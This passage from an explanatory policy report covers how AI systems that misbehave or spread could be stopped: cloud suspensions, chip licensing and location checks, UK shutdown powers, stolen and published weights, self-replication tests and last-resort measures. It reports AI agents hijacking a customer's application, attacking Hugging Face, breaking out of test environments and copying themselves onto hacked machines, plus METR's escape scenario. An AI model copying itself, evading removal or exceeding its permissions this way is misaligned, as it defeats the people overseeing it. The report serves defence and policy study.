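Shutting down a machine erases its memory, which can hold evidence. The company can first cut the machines' network connections, which ends the attack within seconds, then copy their disks and memory before shutting them down. It should also lock the customer's storage so that the customer can't download the weights and stolen passwords and start again elsewhere.

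Finally, the company looks for other copies. Large clouds are divided into regions, so a responder who checks only the London machines will miss any that the same customer runs in Ohio. Copies may also be running under other accounts that share the customer's payment card. The company can't see into a competitor's cloud. It can warn the competitor, but contracts and privacy law may limit what it can pass on.

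The account holder may also be a victim, like the customer of the cloud service Modal whose application OpenAI's agents took over. Suspending that customer's whole account would have punished an innocent business. Isolating only the hijacked machines is better in such cases, unless the attacker has also stolen the account's main credentials.

An AI company may rent its computers from a cloud company. If a shop's refund agent that uses the AI company's model misbehaves, the cloud company sees only the AI company's account, and suspending that account would cut off every business that uses the model. The AI company can block only that shop, so it is the better one to contact.

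### What the provider knows about its customers

A cloud company can learn a lot about what a customer is running without opening the customer's files. Its billing records show how many accelerators the customer rents and for how long. Its network equipment records how much data goes in and out, and to which addresses. Sensors show how hard the chips are working. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and most of the data moves between those chips. A model that answers the public is busier by day and sends out many short replies.

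These records don't show whether 16 accelerators are generating refund emails or scam emails. Connections to thousands of login pages would be suspicious, but a security firm testing its clients' websites might also make them. Some customers also pay for encrypted memory that the cloud company can't read. This encryption protects medical records from a dishonest employee at the cloud company, but it leaves investigators with less evidence after a shutdown.

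Knowing what a machine did is of limited use if the customer gave a false name. At the start of 2026, US cloud companies had no general federal duty to check who their customers were. In January 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one in January 2025. The other, from 2021, stayed in force, but the department did not issue a final rule in 2025.

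In May 2025 the department warned cloud companies that they may need an export licence if they know that a customer from a country such as China will use rented chips to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But that duty depends on what the company knows, so a company that asks its customers few questions will rarely have to apply for a licence.

The 2024 proposal covered only foreign customers, but a cloud company can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, as Anthropic found in June 2026. A foreign buyer could also rent through an American front company. Checks on everyone who rents more than, say, 100 accelerators at once would affect far fewer people than passport checks on every chatbot user, but they would miss the password thief with 16 accelerators.

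### Chips that stop unless someone renews their licence

A cloud company can't switch off chips in somebody else's building. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed building controls into advanced AI chips so that they would run only with a current licence.

Each chip would have a protected area that the owner can't alter. There it would check a licence signed by a licensing body, much as the shop's gateway checks an agent's token. The owner would have to renew the licence before it ran out, and if the licensing body refused or did nothing, the chip would stop. Disconnecting the chip from the licensing body would therefore eventually stop it, whereas a machine with an ordinary kill switch keeps running if the switch is disconnected.

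How quickly a chip stops depends on the length of its licence. If licences last 30 days and a problem arises at a random moment, the chip will keep running for 15 days on average. That may be acceptable for a smuggled chip, which its new owner hopes to use for years, but it is far too slow for an agent that is attacking a company now. One-hour licences would stop the chip much sooner, but a country with 100,000 licensed chips would need 2.4 million renewals a day. If the licensing service failed, every chip would stop within the hour, including those in hospitals.

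The chip also has to know the date to tell when a licence has expired, so an owner who can stop its clock can make the licence last forever. One solution is to license a fixed amount of computing, which the chip counts itself.

Aarne and colleagues point out that many of the necessary parts already exist. An iPhone, for example, blocks unauthorised apps. But an AI chip's owner may be a government laboratory that can take the chip apart, so the protection would have to be much stronger. Licensing would also not affect most of the chips sold before it began, which can keep working for years.

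### Checking where a chip is

Since 2024, US lawmakers have focused on the more modest aim of finding out where exported chips are. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from Transformer, describes smuggling networks worth billions and vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s, which US rules bar from China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of diversion.

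*Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law-review note, sorts location checks into three types. The device can report its own position, but its owner may be able to falsify the report. A checker can infer the position from the chip's network connection, but a relay in another country could disguise it. The third method, measuring delay, has been the most promising in practice, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on H100s.

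The delay method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and gets the signed answer back 10 milliseconds later, the signal took at most five milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem nearer. The method works only if the signing key stays inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the challenges.

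Slow networks cause false alarms for the same reason. If an honest data centre's answer takes 30 milliseconds because of congestion, the check shows only that the chip is within 3,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. The checker can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer, or use a server closer to the data centre.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before export and make companies report tampering or diversion, according to AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the bill, according to *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting it. In late June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) of Michigan filed a chip-security amendment to a larger bill. The amendment begins with a government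 assessment of which mechanisms could reliably detect that someone has illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

Nvidia has built some of the technology. NBC News reported in June 2026 that the company had announced a system the previous December that could meet some of the bill's requirements. But a location check by itself doesn't stop a chip in the wrong country from running, though the US government can punish the seller or refuse the buyer more chips.

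### The case against controls in chips

In an August 2025 statement, Nvidia summed up its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued there that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw for hackers to find and would damage trust in American technology.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that they don't want a kill switch either. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause answers Nvidia's objection to a kill switch as it applies to the bill, but not as it applies to licensing, which is a kill switch by design.

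The risk of hacking is much greater for licensing than for location checks. Someone who stole the licensing body's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and someone who disabled its servers could stop every chip whose licence ran out. Requiring signatures from several organisations would make theft harder but an outage more likely. Chip makers already hold similar keys, which they use to sign software updates for modern chips, and a malicious update could also disable those chips. Licensing would therefore increase an existing risk, and it would add a body that governments could pressure.

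The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares chip security mechanisms to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Only one commercial phone ever used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, revealed a serious flaw that allowed users to shut the government out while still using the encryption. The center mistakenly describes the flaw as one that let outsiders in through the back door. Clipper is a better warning about owners evading a control than about hackers seizing it.

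A delay check raises less concern about surveillance because it reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. Still, a regular record of every chip's location could help an enemy find military data centres, and a government that has the record may later ask for more. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the big chip companies, called the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven", NBC News reported. Others in the industry support the bill, and the companies that signed a letter in favour of it include GeoComply, whose business is checking locations.

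The loss of foreign trust is the hardest objection to answer. Days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Western governments have the same fear about Chinese products. In the June 2026 debate on British cyber security, one MP said Norway and Denmark had found that hundreds of buses imported from China could be switched off remotely. Foreign buyers could have the same fear about an American chip that stops working if the US government doesn't renew its licence, and might choose a weaker Chinese chip instead. Location checks should damage trust less, since the chip works wherever it is. But if the US government later wanted to add a switch, the protected key and the regular contact with a checker would already be in place, so buyers have some reason to doubt the promise that there won't be one.

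### One account or a whole site

Feldgoise and colleagues note that broad interventions vary in how politically and technically feasible they are, and closing a data centre is difficult both politically and technically. If a site has 500 customers and one is running a harmful agent, closing the site also cuts off the other 499.

| | Suspending one account | Closing one site |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses service | The customer and its own users | Every customer there, and services elsewhere that depend on them |
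| What the agent's operator can try | A new account or another cloud company | A copy at another site |
| What must happen before a restart | Confirm who controls the account and replace its credentials | Restore power, cooling, networks and storage, then each customer's systems in order |
| Likely time to restart | Minutes to a day | Days or weeks |

The times in the last row are rough estimates, but two failures in 2025 support the longer one. In September a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, damaged 96 systems, and officials shut down 551 more as a precaution. More than a week later, about four-fifths of the 647 were still down. A planned closure without a fire should be quicker to reverse. In October a software fault disrupted Amazon's cloud in Virginia. Engineers fixed the original fault within three hours, but even though nobody had switched the site off, full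 recovery took more than 14 hours because work had backed up and services depended on one another.

It is also hard to predict who a shutdown would affect. Onwurah told the Commons that she had spent seven years asking how much the government depends on Amazon and Microsoft, and that nobody tracks this across departments. A minister who closed a London site might find out only afterwards which public services ran there.

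Data centres have batteries and diesel generators that keep them running when the electricity is cut off, and a site may have enough fuel for a day or more. Someone inside still has to shut it down, preferably saving customers' data first.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential computer systems and extends them to data centres. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have allowed regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or only of an AI system running in one. The clause had eleven co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru and one independent.

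To use the power, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an essential organisation's computer systems had been compromised, that an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk meant a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

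The definition of "used or deployed" covered systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it left out unreleased models. If a British laboratory's internal test had gone wrong as OpenAI's did the following month, the minister might have had no power to stop it, however severe the harm.

Much of the clause dealt with preparation and restarting. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Before reopening, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The minister would have had seven days to explain an order to Parliament. An operator could have asked the High Court for relief, including compensation, if officials enforced the rules by closing its premises or turning off its systems. The clause gave no similar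 right against the original order.

The technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered on 16 June that the bill already contained a suitable power. According to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026), ministers could direct a regulated organisation when a compromise of its systems, or the threat of one, endangered national security. A direction could require the organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model".

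That power is easier to use in one respect, because a threat is enough and the danger need not be catastrophic. But as Narayan described it, the power applies to organisations whose own systems are at risk. A minister could tell an electricity company to disconnect a dangerous model, but the data centre running the model might not be at risk itself and could keep serving everyone else. Narayan's answer also didn't mention any equipment or exercises like those in the clause. Without them, an order to close a site could take hours to carry out.

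Sobel asked for a meeting, and Narayan agreed. MPs voted on three amendments that day, but not on new clause 12 (Vaz, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). The Commons then passed the bill without the clause.

The idea came back in the House of Lords, where committee sittings on the bill began on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Peers called for emergency powers that included a kill switch, Kelly reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). The government refused again within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), Slashdot's summary of a BBC report. This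 is a good argument against blocking access to a model that foreign attackers can still use. It is a weaker argument against closing a London site that is running an attack, since closing it would at least interrupt the attack until the operator moved it abroad.

In October the government tabled its own amendment, Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) objected in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, and that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from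 hostile states, peers warn* that the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on the 24th.

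## Copies the developer cannot reach

If the government closes a site in London, an operator who has the model's weights can restart the model in another country. The controls still available depend on who has the weights and where the model runs. News reports tend to describe several quite different situations as AI that has "escaped", and different controls are available in each.

| Situation | Who can run the model | What still works | Where that fails |
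|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted agent that calls a remote model | The AI company | Cancelling the agent's account key | The agent has other keys or another supplier |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Suspending a harmful user's rented computers, credentials or accounts | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and anyone the thief shares them with | Tracing the thief and suspending rented computers | The thief owns a data centre or posts the file online |
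| System that copies itself without permission | Nobody in particular | Cleaning machines and fixing the flaws it uses to spread | Copies spread faster than people remove them |

### Self-hosted agents that call a remote model

Many people run an agent on their own laptop or on a rented server. The program, its files and its credentials are stored on that machine, but the model runs on an AI company's servers. If such a program ends up on 500 computers, the AI company can't delete the copies, but each copy needs a response from the model before it can take its next step. If the copies share one account key, the company can cancel the key, and every copy will stop planning at its next request. An ordinary script that the agent has already installed would keep running.

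The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a similar position, because their model was still running on OpenAI's computers. Volunteers have since found more websites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters had earlier described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, trading answers to a timed test on an abandoned German wiki. The messages show that the agents' activity had spread widely, but they don't show that a model had been copied.

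Cutting off a remote model is harder if the agent has stolen keys from honest customers. If the 500 copies use 50 stolen keys, the company has to find all 50, and each cancellation interrupts an innocent business. The company can search for requests that contain the same unusual instructions, which the copies probably share. The agent may also be able to switch to another supplier, or to an open-weight model on the same computer, which would leave no service to cut off.

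### Why withdrawing published weights does not recall them

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer has no account to close and never sees the prompts. The developer can delete the download page, but copies already downloaded keep working, and other websites, called mirrors, may offer the same file.

A website could look for forbidden files by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single number in the weights produces a different one. Users change the weights all the time for ordinary reasons, such as when they fine-tune a model, merge it with another, or compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

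Compressed models can run on very modest hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a small computer with 4 GB of memory. The compressed file took up 768 megabytes, less than many films. The model followed its rules at first, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices and did not exist. A model this small isn't much of a threat, but its weights fit on almost any device.

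Much stronger models are also available to download. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, outperformed every other open-weight model in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. It came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks for agents, and beat them on some. It can handle a million tokens (word fragments) at once, and a new method cuts the computation per token at that length by a factor of 2.9. In another technique, a small model drafts text for the large one to accept or reject, and the large model now accepts 5.47 tokens at a time, up from 4.56 in GLM-5.1. Improvements like these make each copy cheaper to run, for malicious users as well as honest ones.

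Withdrawing published weights can still be worthwhile. Many businesses use open models through hosting companies, which can stop offering a model the same day. Law-abiding firms may also stop using a model once its developer warns them about it. But these users were mostly the ones least likely to cause harm.

### Benefits of open release and the marginal-risk argument

Open weights are useful partly because nobody can take them back. A hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a foreign company doesn't have to worry about an order like Lutnick's. Researchers can study the weights directly. When commercial models refused to analyse the logs of the July attack, Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

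Supporters of open release also argue that a model's danger should be measured by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* in 2024. If a criminal can already write a convincing scam email with ten free models, an eleventh adds almost no risk. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it showed that at least eight other models could do what the Fable 5 jailbreak had unlocked.

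The argument's weakness is that its baseline moves. Suppose each new open model is 10 per cent better at finding software flaws than the last. Each release looks like a small step, but after ten more releases the best open model is about 2.6 times as good as the first. A developer that compared its model only with last month's would never find a reason to stop releasing models. Marginal risk is also difficult to judge on the day of release, because users may later connect the model to tools nobody had thought of.

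A developer could offer a model as a hosted service for six months, while the developer can still restrict it, and then publish the weights if no serious problems appear. This delays the benefits of publishing the weights, and it achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that most plans for stopping dangerous AI need limits on open release. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of the most advanced AI. They see no technical obstacle to restricting release, so the obstacles are political. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune for new dangerous purposes are technical alternatives, but both are much less developed. If either worked, a developer could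 publish weights and keep some control over them.

The marginal-risk argument seems persuasive for most models, since they add little to what is already available. It is weakest for the first open model with a seriously dangerous ability, because nothing comparable is available yet and the developer can't undo the release.

### Stolen weights

A thief usually starts with one copy of the weights and has good reason not to share it. The best time to intervene is before that copy leaves the developer's servers. Sending out 1,000 GB of weights at one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, the same transfer takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing it. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits. They also make it harder for an AI model to send out its own weights.

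Once someone has stolen the weights, the developer can't disable them remotely. But a large model needs several servers to run, and if the thief rents them, a cloud company that recognises what is happening can cut off access. A government that steals the weights can avoid this risk if it has its own data centres.

A thief may also post the file publicly, which has the same effect as publishing the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later someone put them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept passing them on, so a single leak was enough to end Meta's control over who had the weights.

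### What tests of self-replication have measured

A system that spreads by itself has to obtain weights, find computers to run them on, pay for or steal what it needs, and avoid being removed. *RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tests these four abilities separately in 20 groups of tasks. For example, an agent may have to sign up for a cloud account in a simulation, or start a copy on a second machine and see whether that copy can start another.

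AISI tested seven leading models. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model succeeded at least once in ten tries more than half the time. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 of the 20. This scoring is generous, because somebody might notice a real system before it had made ten attempts. The models were good at using cloud companies' websites, but had trouble getting weights past realistic defences and setting up copies that would last. They all failed to fool an identity check with a faked document and selfie, though AISI expected that to change with better image generators.

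A model that fails an essential task in the benchmark probably can't spread on its own, but passing every task separately doesn't prove that it could do them all in a row. Some of the failures may have been due to reluctance, since models sometimes noticed they were in a simulation and refused to go on. *SOCK* (2025), a later benchmark, cites evidence that more capable models generally get further towards replication.

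In May 2026 the research group Palisade gave agents access to a network of deliberately vulnerable machines (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). An agent succeeded if it broke into a machine, copied a model and its own program onto it, and got the copy running.

| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% |
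| Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% |

The Decoder reported that the success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 a year later. But Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so it copied Qwen, an open-weight model. If it did this in the real world, Anthropic could cut off the original agent but not the Qwen copies. Only the results in which Qwen copied itself show self-replication in the strict sense. Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a single accelerator, and in one run it spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Police would need help from four countries to shut down those four copies.

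These machines were easier targets than most. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that large models could move around unnoticed, and worried more about criminals using agents to automate ordinary hacking. Size only modestly hinders the copying of small models. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 27 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in 36 minutes. A company that watches its outgoing traffic should notice such a transfer, but most households wouldn't.

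In October Anthropic looked at whether a replicator could run on household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, think that small models may be only months away from doing this. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100,000-token task would take about three days. That fits their estimate that such a replicator might take days to double in number.

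They also tested whether models could spread from one device to the next. Models with up to 30 billion parameters completed many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Saxton reports that GLM-5.2 did much better, reaching all eight simulated devices in four of five trials. But the devices accepted connections without a password, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The researchers describe the results as an upper bound. GLM-5.2 is also much larger than the models that fit on these boxes, so nobody has yet shown one model that is both small enough to run on them and capable enough to spread. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 at this by the end of 2026.

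Anthropic sells access to models without releasing their weights, so warnings about open weights suit its business. Still, its researchers reported the limitations that make their result less alarming and acknowledged, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

### Whether it has happened outside a test

Nobody has publicly documented an AI system that kept copying itself and kept those copies running outside a test. According to *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), AI agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but a full escape, after which the developer no longer controls the system, is still hypothetical.

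METR considered what might follow such an escape in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024. In its scenario, AI agents obtain a copy of their weights, earn money to get more hardware, and divide themselves among hidden groups of computers. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 per cent of the market for email fraud in which criminals impersonate a business contact to redirect payments. The agents could get round identity checks with shell companies or buy gaming computers in shops. Authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down all the hidden groups, according to PulseAugur's summary of the analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

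METR nevertheless decided not to give replication its own threshold in its evaluations. It preferred to measure general autonomy and the ability to adapt, which a replicator would need anyway. METR's more recent *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments inside those companies. These deployments would run on the companies' own computers, where the companies could switch off any they found.

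Predictions for the wider internet vary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026). The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in recent incidents had done "exactly what they were trained to do" in sandboxes with very lax security. Misra's point helps explain those incidents, but it is little evidence of whether replication can be stopped, since computer worms have no wishes of their own either and have spread for decades.

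Money may be a bigger obstacle than METR's scenario suggests. If each copy needs one rented accelerator at two dollars an hour, ten thousand copies would cost $480,000 a day, before the cost of any new ones. An income of $200 million a year would support about 11,400 copies, and it would have to come from crimes that banks and police are already trying to stop. Hijacked hardware avoids the rental cost, but as the TV boxes show, it may be very slow.

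### How quickly copies could grow back

A simple model of growth helps to show what removal has to achieve:

*N(t) = N₀ e^((r − d)t)*

Here *N₀* is the number of copies at the start and *N(t)* is the number after *t* days. The copying rate *r* is the number of new copies each copy makes per day, and the removal rate *d* is the share of copies that defenders remove per day. If each copy makes a new one about every ten days (*r* = 0.10) and defenders remove about one copy in twenty each day (*d* = 0.05), the number of copies doubles in ln 2 / (0.10 − 0.05), or about 14 days.

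Suppose there are 10,000 copies and a large operation removes all but 100. If removal then stops, the number grows at the full copying rate of 0.10 per day and returns to 10,000 after ln 100 / 0.10, or about 46 days. If defenders kept removing one copy in twenty each day, the regrowth would take 92 days. The number falls only if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. At a removal rate of 0.15 per day, it would halve every 14 days, and getting from 10,000 copies to one would still take about half a year.

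The model's main assumption is that free hardware never runs out. Suppose the software can enter only 20,000 machines. Once half of them have a copy, half of all attempts to spread reach a machine that already has one, so the copying rate falls to 0.05 and equals the removal rate. The number of copies then levels off at 10,000. Securing half of the 20,000 machines would lower that level to 5,000, even if nobody got better at finding copies.

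The model also treats the rates as constant and all copies as alike. Copies on a neglected TV box may last for years while copies on a bank's computers last for minutes, so those that survive a clean-up tend to be the hardest to reach. Identical copies may also share a weakness that lets defenders remove most of them at once. Nobody has measured *r* or *d* for a self-copying AI system outside a test, so these figures show only how the quantities are related.

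### What happened with Conficker and Emotet

Removal rates for ordinary malicious software are better known. Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. Estimates of the number of infected machines in January 2009 ranged from about 9 million to 15 million. The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that somebody can control remotely.

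Early versions of the Conficker worm generated 250 new web addresses a day, where infected computers looked for commands. In February 2009 Microsoft, security companies, researchers and organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. The worm's authors responded with a version that could choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than a hundred national and other domains, so the group had to persuade registries around the world to help. The group largely succeeded in keeping the worm's authors from using the infected computers.

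Cleaning the computers went much worse. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten studied six years of data from infected machines. Nearly a million were still infected at the end, even though the attackers had long since given up. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect. The number of infected machines fell from between 9 and 15 million to one million in six years, or roughly 0.1 per cent a day (*d* = 0.001). This is a net figure, since the worm was still infecting some machines, and few owners felt any urgency about a botnet that no longer did anything. Even so, it is fifty times lower than the removal rate in the example above.

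Police were able to remove the Emotet botnet from infected computers because it relied on central servers. Criminals spread Emotet through email and sold access to the computers it infected. US prosecutors counted more than 1.6 million victims' computers in less than ten months. German police began investigating in August 2018, and in January 2021 authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took over the servers, with Europol and Eurojust coordinating. Infected computers then connected to servers the police controlled, and the police sent them an update that removed Emotet on 25 April.

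Police preparation for seizing the Emotet botnet took more than two years, the seizure about a day, and the automatic clean-up three months. The police had removed the copies, but some people who could make new ones were still at large, and in November 2021 criminals started Emotet again using machines that another botnet had already infected.

A self-copying AI system could be harder to remove than Conficker or Emotet. Computers infected with Conficker had to reach its creators, and those infected with Emotet had to contact its servers, which gave defenders somewhere to intervene. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on household devices would have no central point to shut off, and that it might work out how to enter unfamiliar devices by itself. But Conficker was a tiny file that ran unnoticed in the background, while a model takes up gigabytes and keeps a processor busy. Someone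 might replace a television because it had become too slow, and so remove a copy without knowing it was there.

### Last resorts

If copies spread around the world and threatened large numbers of people, a government might consider measures that would harm everybody. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who doubted that people would use a kill switch, studied several of these measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). The paper covers only options that the United States might carry out quickly, on its own and with worldwide effect.

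| Option | What it would require | What could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Roughly 150 explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Shielded computers and stored backups |
| Withdrawing the routes that connect large networks | Control of nearly all the biggest network operators, many of them outside the US | Links through smaller and private networks |
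| Shutting down the system that looks up internet names | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them in the US | Software that connects by numerical address |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |
| Releasing software to hunt the AI or take its computing power | Tools that don't exist yet | Unknown |

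The nuclear option is the worst of these. The pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion can damage electronics, but it is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would therefore take about 150 explosions. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centres are often built rather like that. Power grids are more exposed, so the attack might leave the AI's computers intact while cutting off people's electricity. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a war.

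Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of water and power systems. The easiest part to attack is the system that looks up names. Vermeer notes that its three operators outside the US are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all US allies. However, many computers store recent answers, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. Software can also work without names if it has stored the numerical addresses, and Vermeer thinks a capable AI could probably do this. People would have much more trouble, because names exist mainly for their convenience.

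Physical disconnection would be more reliable but is nearly impossible worldwide. There are more than 1,500 internet exchanges, where networks pass traffic to each other, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. That would slow a replicator that needs to send 27 GB to each new machine, but it wouldn't stop one from spreading within a city.

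An internet shutdown would also leave existing copies where they are. In the growth model, it lowers the copying rate, but it probably lowers the removal rate too, because security updates travel over the same internet and the people cleaning up use it to coordinate. If both rates fell to zero, all 10,000 copies would still be there when the connections came back. The shutdown would therefore be worth the disruption only if people could use the pause to remove copies.

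Hunter software might be able to do that with less damage. Vermeer describes one kind that would remove the AI from infected machines and another, "digital vermin", that would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs. The second kind seems likely to harm the computers' owners as much as the AI. Something like the first was tried in August 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Welchia's traffic clogged networks and affected Air Canada's check-in system, among others. The police clean-up of Emotet worked better because police sent it only to machines that were already connecting to their servers.

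Barnett and colleagues reach a similar view of the extreme measures. They consider shutting down an AI system fairly straightforward if it is confined to data centres, but aren't sure it is technically possible once the system has spread to personal computers. They list electromagnetic weapons, partial power cuts and cyber weapons as subjects for research, but don't claim that any would work. If the copies are known to be in one region, cutting the power there would do far less harm than a worldwide measure.

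Finding out who or what is behind an attack could be the hardest part of responding to it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They kept needing this information. If officials can't tell a rogue system from a foreign state's attack, they may cut off or retaliate against the wrong country.

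Less drastic measures have to be in place beforehand. Barnett and colleagues suggest stricter identity checks at cloud companies, banks and freelance work websites, where an AI system might get computers or money. They also suggest finding and fixing software flaws before an AI system can use them. Fixing these flaws also helps against human criminals, so it is worth doing even if no replicator ever appears. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to make devices harder to enter but also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". A manufacturer can require a password on a new TV box at almost no cost, but many cheap boxes already in people's homes will never get another update.

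## Who may order a restriction, and how

A cloud company can suspend a customer, and an AI company can withdraw a model, without asking anyone. A government needs a legal power to make them do so. In June 2026 the US government used an export law because it had no law written for the purpose. By the end of November the European Union had a power of this kind over general-purpose models, while Congress and California were still discussing proposals.

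### The steps of a shutdown order

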